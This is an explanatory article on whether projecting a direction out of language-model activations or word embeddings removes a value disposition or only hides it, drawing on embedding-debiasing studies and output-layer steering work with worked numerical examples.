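# Does projecting out a direction remove a value disposition from a language model, or only hide it?

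## What would it mean to remove a value disposition from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training gives the model tendencies as well as knowledge. For example, it may tend to be kind, to defer to the person asking, or to judge wrongdoers severely. Researchers can often weaken such a tendency by finding a direction in the model's internal vectors that is associated with it and subtracting that direction, sometimes only at the last step before the model picks a token. This edit takes little compute and changes the model's answers, but it is harder to tell whether it removes the tendency or only hides it. A similar edit to word embeddings, an older way of representing words as vectors, eliminated gender bias according to the method's own measure but left most of the underlying structure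 in place.

### From tokens to word scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a set of modules that all add to one running vector. The vector starts as a token's embedding, which is a row of numbers from a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feedforward block computes something further from the result, and both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096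 numbers per token.

After the last layer, the model uses a second table, the output matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final residual vector by each token's output vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's logit, its raw score for coming next. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model draws its next token.

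Since the modules only add to the residual stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from every attention head and feedforward block. A preference for "prison" over "fine" may therefore come from dozens of components at different depths in the network. Whether a single direction carries all of any particular preference is therefore an open question.

### Finding a direction and projecting it out

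The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, use it for ten human values, including benevolence and power. They give a model 26,334 real user queries and have a second model sort the answers by whether they express a given value. They average the residual vectors over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group. The difference between the two group averages is the direction for that value.

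Suppose a residual stream had only two numbers, and that it averaged (5, 6) for answers that recommend harsh punishment and (2, 2) for the rest. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8).

This recipe assumes that one global direction fits the concept. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that this holds only if the concept looks much the same everywhere in the model's internal space, and that in practice the vectors often form clusters that depend on context. A direction computed from criminal cases may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does with school discipline.

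With u in hand, the projection edit takes any vector h and removes the part of it that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

*Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) uses this same operation, h′ = h − (h·u)u. The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along the unit vector u, and the formula subtracts that much. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (7, 1), then h·u = 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 and 5u = (3, 4), so h′ = (4, −3). Nothing is left along u, because 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

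Suppose the toy model has two words, "prison" with the output vector (1, 1) and "fine" with (1, 0). Before the edit, their logits are 8 and 7, and softmax gives "prison" a probability of about 73 per cent. After the edit, the logits are 1 and 4, and the probability of "prison" drops to about 5 per cent. The preference has flipped, but h′ still distinguishes the two words. The edit removed one of two dimensions here. In a model like Gaperon, it would remove one of 4,096 and leave the rest unchanged.

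A developer can apply the formula at several points in the model, and the choice matters. They can project u out of the final residual vector h, just before the output matrix, or out of every token's output vector w in the matrix itself. Both edits give the same token scores, because removing the u-component from either vector changes the dot product h·w to h·w − (h·u)(w·u). Both are output-space edits, which change how the model scores tokens but not the computation before that step.

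Editing a middle layer changes the vector that every later layer receives, but a later layer can add the removed component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes a direction found at layer 40 of a model and projects it out at all 80 layers.

The last option is to change the weights, the numbers that training sets. The developer replaces each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W′ = W − u(uᵀW), so that its output has no component along u. The edit is saved with the model, so it doesn't have to be applied separately at run time. If the developer edits everything that writes to the stream this way, including the embeddings, the effect on the model's computation is the same as projecting out u after every write at run time.

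### A disposition is not the same as knowledge

Philosophers often illustrate dispositions with a fragile glass, which is disposed to break when struck even while it stands untouched on a shelf. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, a blow will no longer break it. On the common reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the wrapped glass is as fragile as ever, and the packing masks the fragility by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the break. Choi and Gundersen hold instead that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, and is disposed only to break when struck without packing. This disagreement seems to matter little for a language model. Philosophers on both sides expect the glass to break if it is struck after the packing is removed, and somebody using the model needs the equivalent prediction about its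 behavior.

A workable definition of a value disposition, drawn from three papers, is a model's stable tendency to favour or act on some value across many contexts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" behind its subjective judgements in diverse contexts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) takes from the psychology of human values the idea that values guide trade-offs when norms or incentives conflict. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, also requires a value-like disposition to hold across surface variation and persist without immediate signals of approval.

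The definition does not require character in the full sense. Zare argues that such character would need a lasting self-model and real stakes, which current models lack, but a tendency to recommend prison requires neither. The definition also excludes role-play. Han and colleagues separate the values a model expresses unprompted from those it expresses because an instruction tells it to. If a user asks a model to play a harsh judge and it recommends execution, that shows it can follow instructions, but its disposition is what it recommends when nobody has asked for severity.

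A model can know what a value is without favouring it. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can explain that people with psychosis should take their medication and get regular sleep, but has also talked such people out of taking their medication. A model with no disposition towards cruelty should still recognise cruelty, or it could not moderate a forum, summarise a war novel or notice that a request is cruel. Removing its ability to tell cruelty from kindness would make it less useful and probably no kinder.

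If a classifier can still detect cruelty in the model's internal vectors after an edit, that alone does not show that the disposition survived, because the vectors should carry that information anyway. A related problem affects how the direction is found. The difference in means is computed from answers that contain harsh recommendations, so the direction may partly represent the presence of harsh words, and only partly whatever led the model to choose them.

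*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a feature becomes evident in a model's activations, but that the weights encode it by disposing parts of the network to activate on certain inputs. A residual vector on one occasion is therefore closer to a manifestation of a disposition than to the disposition itself. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for making models forget, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) conclude that true removal must modify the parameters. Modifying them may be necessary, but it can hardly be sufficient, because a weight edit can reproduce a run-time projection exactly.

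### Four things that "removed" can mean

When a developer announces that an edit has removed a disposition, the announcement could stand for any of these claims:

1. The outputs in the developer's tests no longer show it.
2. A new classifier, trained on the edited model's internal vectors, cannot read it.
3. No other path inside the model produces the behaviour.
4. Nobody can cheaply bring it back.

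Suppose a model favours harsh punishment. It recommends jail for a first-time shoplifter, expulsion for a pupil who copied an essay, and dismissal for a clerk who was late three times. The developer gathers harsh and lenient answers, uses them to compute the direction u, and projects u out of the final residual vector. The model now recommends fines and warnings on a few hundred new questions about offenders, so the claim about tested outputs is true.

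It is also the weakest of the four. Zare notes that the same acceptable answer can come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a habit tied to evaluation cues, or a refusal mechanism, and that we can't tell which from the answer alone. After a projection, the answer could also come from a model whose computation still leads to "prison" but whose scoring step keeps the model from outputting that word.

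The edit comes after the last layer, so it leaves the earlier vectors for any given text unchanged. A probe, a separate classifier trained on those vectors, might predict from the layer 20 vectors whether the unedited model would have said "jail" for each offender. How concerning this is depends on what the probe has learned. It may have learned only which penalties are severe, which is knowledge the model needs. But if it can predict which of two penalties the model would choose when the description of the offence doesn't settle the choice, it detects something much closer to the disposition itself.

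The disposition can also affect the output by other paths. A court's software supplier might ask the edited model to rate each offender from 1 to 10, or to choose between option A, a warning, and option B, six months in jail. "8" and "B" are not harsh words. By the formula above, the edit changes a token's logit by −(h·u)(w·u), so if the output vector w for "B" has almost no component along u, its logit hardly moves. The model can then choose B as often as it did before. The developer's test would not have caught this, because every question in it called for an answer in prose.

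Restoring a model's tendency to favour harsh punishment may take no skill after the direction has been projected out. If a line of code applies the projection, someone can delete that line. If the projection is built into the weights, a little more training on fifty strict decisions about parking might lead the model to recommend jail for shoplifters again. A model that never favoured harshness might come out of the same training strict about parking and not much else. So if the edited model becomes harsh on other matters too, most of what produced the old behaviour was presumably still in place.

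Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that machine unlearning should be defined by comparison with a retrained model. Under their definition, unlearning a subset F of the training data D succeeds if the distance between the updated model and one retrained from scratch without F is at most some small tolerance τ. Measures of output failure, such as whether the model still gives the old answer, cannot establish this. The definition does not transfer neatly to values, because there may be no particular set of documents F that made the model harsh. Yoon and colleagues prefer words like "suppression" or "alignment" for edits that target values. A reference model is still a useful comparison, even if building one is hard.

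These claims need separate tests, because one can be true without the others in more ways than the example shows. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) similarly treats a small output, a recoverable readout and a weakened internal contribution as different outcomes. A disposition can also be readable but harmless, if nothing downstream uses the information. It seems fair to call a disposition suppressed when the tested outputs no longer show it and nobody has established what remains inside. "Removed" should mean that the disposition is absent from behaviour in varied contexts and no easier to bring back than to create in a model that never had it. A classifier's readout is evidence about removal, sometimes strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

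### What is at stake for a deployer

Suppressing a value disposition is sometimes enough. If a firm uses the edited model only for one kind of question and one kind of answer, it may only need outputs that don't show the disposition, as long as its tests resemble the model's actual use. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression by purpose. Data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may only require controlling the model's outputs.

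Most deployments change over time, though. The firm connects the model to a case-management system that requires scores instead of sentences, then trains the model further on its own records, which include several years of strict decisions. The original tests never covered scoring, and the further training may unintentionally undo the edit. Publishing the model adds another risk, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave out a run-time intervention. Yoon and colleagues class such interventions as external filters because they leave the weights unchanged.

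An edit that only hides a disposition can make it harder to notice. Suppose the projection removes harsh words from the model's written reasons but leaves its harsh scores unchanged. The people being assessed will still get severe outcomes, but a reviewer who reads the reasons will see moderate language and lose some of the warning that the original wording gave.

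## What did hard-debiasing of word embeddings leave behind?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Before transformers became standard, developers fed these vectors into search engines, CV parsers and text classifiers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular table that the word2vec algorithm produced from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies, because the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". It is also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

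### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the homemaker analogy but keep the one about queens, so they separated words that have a gender by definition, like "brother" and "queen", from the rest of the vocabulary. They picked 218 of these words with the help of a dictionary, then trained a linear classifier to find more, which brought the list to 6,449. They treated every other word as neutral, including "nurse" and "programmer".

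They next estimated a gender direction. A single pair of words would give a noisy estimate, since "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation, so they used ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. They took the difference between the two word vectors in each pair and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. One axis accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and the gender direction g is the unit vector along that axis.

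The neutralise step projects g out of the vector of each neutral word w and rescales the result to length 1, giving a new vector w′.

Although "babysit" now has no component along g, it can still sit closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in other ways. The equalise step therefore replaces the parts of the two vectors outside g with their average and gives the vectors equal and opposite components along g. Every neutral word is then exactly as close to one as to the other. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) count 52 such pairs in *It's All in the Name*. One drawback, which Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge, is that "grandfather" loses its separate sense in "to grandfather a regulation".

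The two steps together are called hard-debiasing. To measure bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine between g and each neutral word's vector. For 327 occupations, the average was 0.08 before the edit. After the edit, the cosine is zero for every neutral word, whatever its original vector, because the edit removes the component along g that the cosine measures.

A program generated the 150 best she–he analogies from the vectors, and ten crowd workers judged each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before hard-debiasing and 6% after it. The edit changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

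The crowd result depends on g more than it appears to. The program scores two words by how closely the difference between them aligns with the difference between "she" and "he". After equalising, the she–he difference lies entirely along g, and the difference between two neutral words has no component along g. Two neutral words can therefore never score above zero, even if each is still strongly associated with other stereotyped words.

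### GN-GloVe puts gender in one coordinate

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to deal with gender during training instead. They added two terms to the objective of GloVe, an algorithm that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. The first term pushes male and female seed words apart in the last coordinate of the vector. The second penalises neutral words for any component along the gender direction in the remaining coordinates. The resulting embedding is called GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe). A developer who wants no gender information can drop its last coordinate.

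Zhao and colleagues measured the average projection of occupation words on the he–she direction, which is nearly the same measure the earlier work used. The average was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe after hard-debiasing.

### The tests that Gonen and Goldberg ran

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". They took the published vectors, removed words that are gendered by definition, and labelled the remaining words as male-biased or female-biased by their projection on he–she in the original vectors. Then they checked whether those labels could be recovered from the edited vectors.

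The clustering test used k-means to sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without using their gender labels. If no trace of gender were left, the groups would match the labels about 50% of the time.

The neighbour test checks which words are closest to a given word. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it may still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased, and correlated that number with the word's own original bias. They repeated this for the list of professions used in both debiasing papers.

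The classifier test used the 5,000 most biased words. A support vector machine with a nonlinear (RBF) kernel was trained on 1,000 of them, then predicted the gender label that each of the other 4,000 had before debiasing.

| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
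| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Hard-debiasing raised the classifier's error rate from 1.75% to 11.12%, but the classifier still recovered most of the old labels. GN-GloVe's words are harder to cluster than the hard-debiased ones but easier to classify. This is possible because k-means separates the data along its most prominent split, while a trained classifier can use a much fainter one.

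The remaining experiments used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of words by their average cosine similarity to two other sets. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether male and female first names still differed in their association with career versus family words, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts. They used names because the edits had already dealt with words like "girl" and "brother". The p-values were 0 (as reported), 0.00016 and 0.0467, respectively, for the hard-debiased vectors, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. All six associations were still statistically significant, although the science result for hard-debiased vectors only just was.

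### Why the neighbours stay put

Gonen and Goldberg remark that most word pairs keep their previous similarity "almost by definition". The algebra is short. Take two neutral words w and v, both of length 1, and multiply out their projected vectors:

(w − (w·g)g) · (v − (v·g)g)

This gives w·v, two cross terms of −(w·g)(v·g) each, and one term of +(w·g)(v·g), because g·g = 1. One cross term cancels, so before any rescaling the new similarity is

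w·v − (w·g)(v·g).

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, prove a general version in which removing each direction subtracts one such product.

The product of two words' gender components is small because both are fractions. Suppose two strongly gendered words have a similarity of 0.60 and gender components of 0.25 and 0.30. The edit subtracts their product, 0.075, which leaves 0.525. It also shortens the vectors to about 0.968 and 0.954, so rescaling them to length 1 raises the similarity to about 0.57. For two words at the occupation average of 0.08, a similarity of 0.60 falls to about 0.597.

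If one word leans male and the other female, the product is negative and the edit moves them closer together, so the two clusters move slightly towards each other. Weak similarities can also change a lot in relative terms. If the first pair had started at 0.10 instead of 0.60, it would have ended near 0.03. The edit can therefore reorder loosely related words while leaving close neighbours almost unchanged.

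The formula also affects how much evidence the experiments provide. K-means, nearest neighbours, WEAT and an RBF classifier all depend on unit-length vectors only through their dot products. If debiasing barely changes those products, all four tests should give roughly the same results as before. The tests usefully show what the remaining structure allows, but they largely reflect one fact, so they are not fully independent findings.

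### Was the leftover structure bias?

Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of this coming. They defined "indirect bias" as an association between neutral words that arises from gender, and gave the example of "receptionist", which is much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured it for a pair of words by the share of the similarity that disappears when g is projected out and the vectors are rescaled:

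β(w, v) = (w·v − w′·v′) / (w·v).

The share of similarity due to gender, β, was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", compared with only about 5% in the worked example above, where the starting similarity was 0.60. After hard-debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of a softball–football axis, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" had moved up.

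Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that the earlier work treated indirect bias mostly as a nuance and never measured how much of it remained. The second objection seems fair. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that indirect bias was hard to quantify without a ground truth, reported the softball example, and still concluded that their algorithm significantly reduced it. β also counts only the similarity that comes from the words' components along g, so it is zero for any two neutralised words, even if they are close because both are stereotypically female.

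It is harder to say how much of the surviving structure debiasing *should* have removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly aimed to preserve associations within stereotyped topics such as fashion or football. The most female-biased words in Gonen and Goldberg's list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased include "training camp" and "journeyman". Words like these would cluster by topic in any useful embedding, so the 92.5% presumably reflects both stereotype and ordinary meaning. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the remaining associations can still cause harm. A program trained on past hiring decisions to sort CVs could favour men without using the word "he", by picking up words that go with male applicants and generalising to similar ones. Applicants could be harmed in this way whether the cluster counts as a topic or a stereotype.

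Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, defend projection on different grounds. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as man–woman if its co-occurrence statistic is the same with both words. They prove that projection makes every word outside the chosen pairs unbiased in this sense if three conditions hold: the embedding reproduces the corpus statistics exactly, the vectors have not been rescaled beforehand, and the edit removes the full span of the pair differences, not just their main axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure violates the last two. Even when all three hold, the guarantee covers only the pairs used. A word neutralised with man–woman may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why the clusters survive.

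They also criticise WEAT. When each set contains only one word, the effect size is always at its maximum in one direction or the other, and changing the comparison words can reverse the direction. For example, "door" comes out as more male than "curtain" when the comparison words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man". Gonen and Goldberg avoided this extreme case by using sets of eight words, but the association tests are probably still the weakest part of their evidence.

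Vargas and Cotterell replaced the linear projection with several nonlinear versions and found no clear improvement on any of their tests. When they reran the linear projection, the professions correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.675, much as before, but classifier accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2%, far below Gonen and Goldberg's 88.88%. Vargas and Cotterell had neutralised every word, including the gendered ones, and skipped the equalise step. The amount left behind evidently depends a good deal on such details, though 70.2% is still well above chance.

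In one study, changing the training text reduced indirect bias more than projection did. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words in a random half of the documents, along with first names matched by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Training on this text cut the purity of the gender clusters by 49% on average, while none of the projection methods they tried mitigated indirect bias. In one of their two corpora, the swaps also removed the significant WEAT associations for mathematics and science, but the one between careers and family remained. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, trained vectors against a second network that was trained to predict their gender component. Clustering accuracy fell to 66%, compared with 88.9% for projection, but this is weak evidence because the training text was Kafka's *Metamorphosis*,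 with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. Later erasure methods also remove more bias than a single projection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports a professions correlation of 0.852 before editing, 0.73 after repeated linear projections and 0.598 after a nonlinear method.

### Effects on applications

None of these tests involves a program that uses the vectors, but Zhao and colleagues ran one that does. They trained a coreference system, which works out which person a pronoun refers to, as in "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." They trained it on each embedding and compared its scores on sentences that fit gender stereotypes with its scores on the same sentences with the pronoun switched. The gap was 30.2 points with ordinary GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with hard-debiased GloVe. Hard-debiasing therefore roughly halved the bias in this application,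 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit was purely cosmetic.

In occupation classification, by contrast, hard-debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network to identify people's jobs from about 397,000 online biographies. Its rate of correct identification differed between women and men by an average of 0.091 across 28 occupations with ordinary GloVe vectors, and by 0.119 with hard-debiased ones. A separate classifier could also identify the subject's gender from the trained network slightly more often, 88% of the time instead of 86%.

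Prost and colleagues' explanation is that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that the small gender components of these words act as noise. On this account, hard-debiasing removes the noise but leaves "she" and "Mrs" untouched, which makes the gender signal from those words clearer. When they neutralised every word in the vocabulary and also equalised the pairs, the gap fell to 0.069 and the gender readout to 66%. Projection alone, also applied to every word, gave a gap of 0.103, which is still worse than no edit.

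These results are mixed, and so is the wider literature on whether measures of bias in an embedding predict bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, raised and lowered the bias of English and Spanish embeddings, trained hundreds of coreference and hate-speech systems on them, and found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and the bias of the finished systems. They deliberately left out projection methods. Citing Gonen and Goldberg, they expected an edit that leaves the clusters in place to change the WEAT score without changing the application's bias. They didn't test this, and Zhao and colleagues' coreference result counts against it.

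Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the correlation was missing because the standard WEAT lists cover school subjects or careers in general, while the coreference test covers particular jobs. When they built WEAT lists from the words in the coreference test, the correlation across 45 embeddings rose from around zero to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, it stayed small even with matched lists. Even where the correlation was high, a WEAT score of zero did not mean the bias was gone. At that score, the coreference system still had a gap of about 0.1 in its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

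### What carries over to language models

The same circularity applies to language models. If a developer projects out a direction u and then reports that the model's vectors no longer have a component along u, the result only confirms that the projection was applied. The dot-product formula also holds for residual vectors, so two of them will stay about as similar as before unless both have large components along u. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and many of the others could correlate with the one removed.

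The analogy is weaker in other respects. An embedding doesn't choose anything, so the gender association of "nurse" is closer to knowledge than to a disposition. Current language models can hold an association without acting on it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then had them score otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The strength of a model's associations did not reliably predict how much it favoured elite surnames (r = 0.201, p = 0.633). Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a 62 percentage point higher probability of being high-status than common ones, and practically no advantage in its decisions.

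Measuring bias is no easier in language models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared internal bias measures for five models with bias in occupation classification, and found that some correlated strongly with it and others much less. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), two bias measures correlated strongly when they used the same dataset, but hardly at all when they used different ones (r² = 0.025).

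The largest difference is that a static embedding involves no later computation. The vector for "nurse" in an edited table is the same in every sentence, and its neighbours are most of what anyone can learn from it. A language model computes a new vector for each token in each context, and the layers after an edit may use the leftover structure or ignore it. The model's output depends on each token's logit rather than on similarity between word vectors, and logits can change a great deal while the words keep all their old neighbours.

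In the embedding studies, Prost and colleagues' network is the closest analogue to the later layers of a language model. But they trained it *after* the edit, so it could learn to use whatever gender information was left. A language model's later layers learned their weights from unedited vectors, and they may not use the remaining information until somebody trains the model further.

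## What does a projection at the model's output change?

A projection after the last layer is the easiest kind to analyse, because no later layer acts on the result. The final residual vector is only normalised, a step the toy examples so far have left out, and then multiplied by the output matrix to give the token scores. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) find that, after both steps, projecting out a direction amounts to adding a fixed pattern of bonuses and penalties to the token scores, at a strength that depends on the context.

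### The projection as a bias on words

Let h be the residual vector after the last layer, with d numbers in it and length |h|. The models in the study use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which rescales h to length √d and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain that the model learned in training. If G stands for the gains and W for the output matrix, the logits are

ℓ(h) = (√d / |h|) · W G h.

Now project out a unit vector u, so that h becomes h′ = h − (h·u)u. The dot product h·u equals |h| times the cosine of the angle between h and u. Call that cosine κ. W and G both act linearly, so

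W G h′ = W G h − |h| κ · (W G u).

The last factor, W G u, is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. It depends on the direction and the model's weights but not on the text, so a developer can compute it once and print it. Dang and Ngo call this list the footprint, f, and call κ the gate.

It remains to divide by the new length. The projection removes one side of a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras the length falls from |h| to |h|√(1 − κ²). The logits after the edit are therefore

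ℓ(h′) = [ℓ(h) − √d κ f] / √(1 − κ²).

The footprint determines which tokens move, and the gate determines how far in a given context. The division at the end multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order or affect a model that always picks the top-scoring token. If the model samples, the division makes its choices slightly more predictable, as a lower temperature would, but at κ = 0.1 the factor is only about 1.005.

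Dang and Ngo used the formula to predict the first token that eight edited models would produce, and the prediction matched on 96.1% of prompts. Seven of the models scored above 96%, but Gemma-2-9B scored 82.1%, a shortfall the algebra does not predict.

The edit doesn't change the computation in earlier layers, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix use the last layer's output. Each attention block uses vectors from the layer before it, so the edited vector never enters the cache, where the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. At the next token the model again works from unedited vectors, and whatever made "cruel" likely at the previous position is still there.

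An edit that only reweights words at the output can still change the rest of an answer, because the word the model chooses becomes part of the text it processes next. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics and added it after the last layer. The vector closed more than half the performance gap between the base model and the fully trained one. It worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer, and appending "To" to each prompt by hand produced about three quarters of the gain.

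An edit at an earlier layer has no such simple formula. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the effect of adding a vector αv to the residual stream partway through the network. The final residual vector is then the original stream at that layer, plus αv, plus R(α), the sum of the later layers' outputs computed from the changed stream. Because each layer normalises its input, R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, but its exact value can be found only by running the model. If αv is added after the last layer instead, R(α) is zero because no later layers remain.

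### A near-synonym takes over

Suppose the final state is (3, 4), the direction for cruelty is (1, 0), and the model is choosing between three words. Leaving out the normalisation keeps the numbers simple and does not change the ranking.

| Word | Output vector | Score before | Bias | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruel | (1, 0.3) | 4.2 | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| harsh | (0.2, 0.8) | 3.8 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
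| kind | (0, 0.7) | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

The state has length 5, and its cosine with the direction is 3/5 = 0.6. Each output vector's footprint is its first coordinate, so the three footprints are 1, 0.2 and 0. Multiplying each footprint by 5 × 0.6 gives the three penalties.

The probability of "cruel" falls from 52% to 7%, while "harsh" rises from 35% to 55% and "kind" from 13% to 37%. The edit would look almost completely successful in a test that counts how often the model writes "cruel". It also does some good beyond suppressing that word, since it lowers the odds of "harsh" against "kind" from 2.7 to 1.5. But the most likely word is still a severe one, because most of the score for "harsh" comes from the second coordinate, which the edit does not change.

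The gate can also be negative, as in a context where the model leans away from cruelty and the state is (−3, 4). The scores are then −1.8 for "cruel", 2.6 for "harsh" and 2.8 for "kind", so "kind" scores highest. The projection turns this state into (0, 4) as well, which gives the same final scores as in the table. "Harsh" now scores highest, so the edit has made the model harsher in this context. Because a projection removes a lean away from the direction as completely as a lean towards it, a developer who tests only prompts that used to bring out cruelty would miss this change.

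### Editing the output table instead

Some years before this derivation, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed models' style through the output table. Their method, LM-Steer, presented in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, replaces every token's output vector w with w + εMw. It learns the square matrix M from examples of text with and without some style, and ε sets the strength. Their code applies the matrix to the final state rather than to the table, which gives the same scores. A projection is the special case εM = −uuᵀ.

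Projecting the state after the normalisation has exactly the same effect as projecting each output vector in the table. Dang and Ngo project before the normalisation, so the stretch factor and the learned gains also affect the result, and the equivalent edit of the table differs slightly from that projection.

Han, Xu and colleagues compared LM-Steer with a simpler method that adds the same vector v to every final state. Since (h + v)·w = h·w + v·w, each word gets the same bonus or penalty in every context. They call this a soft word blacklist. A projection is a little more flexible, because the size and sign of its adjustments vary with the context, although their pattern across the vocabulary does not. LM-Steer's full matrix can also favour different words in different contexts.

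LM-Steer's extra flexibility reduced toxicity only slightly more than the soft blacklist did. The test fed 10,000 harmless prompts to GPT-2 models, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and recorded the highest toxicity score among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.527 for the smallest GPT-2 without any edit. On a larger GPT-2, it was 0.270 with the soft blacklist and 0.249 with LM-Steer. Fixed penalties on words therefore achieved most of the improvement on this measure. Human readers saw a smaller difference between LM-Steer and plain GPT-2 than the automatic scores showed. In a comparison of 50 outputs, four student annotators preferred LM-Steer on toxicity in 24.5% of judgements, preferred plain GPT-2 in 19.0%, and called the rest a tie. Han, Xu and colleagues list the method's focus on wording as a limitation, and they don't expect it to handle persuasive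 techniques that involve logical reasoning.

Even a plain logit bias can strongly change how a model writes. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) counted which tokens were typical of, for example, elementary-level texts. At each step, their method adds a constant to the logits of the most typical tokens among those already plausible under the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, 84.5% of the texts matched the intended reading level, compared with 37.1% for prompting alone. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. The models had no instruction tuning, so prompting probably worked less well than it would in a chat model. An and colleagues say their targets concern how a model writes, not what it writes about. They also found that too large a constant made the text worse.

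Edits at the output can control single tokens precisely. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, edited the output vectors of individual tokens in three models and raised or lowered those tokens' average probability by a factor of up to 20, with little effect on the rest of the output. This works because output vectors encode each token's average probability along one common direction. In four models like GPT-2, a linear fit on the output vectors explained 86% to 89% of the variation in average log-probability.

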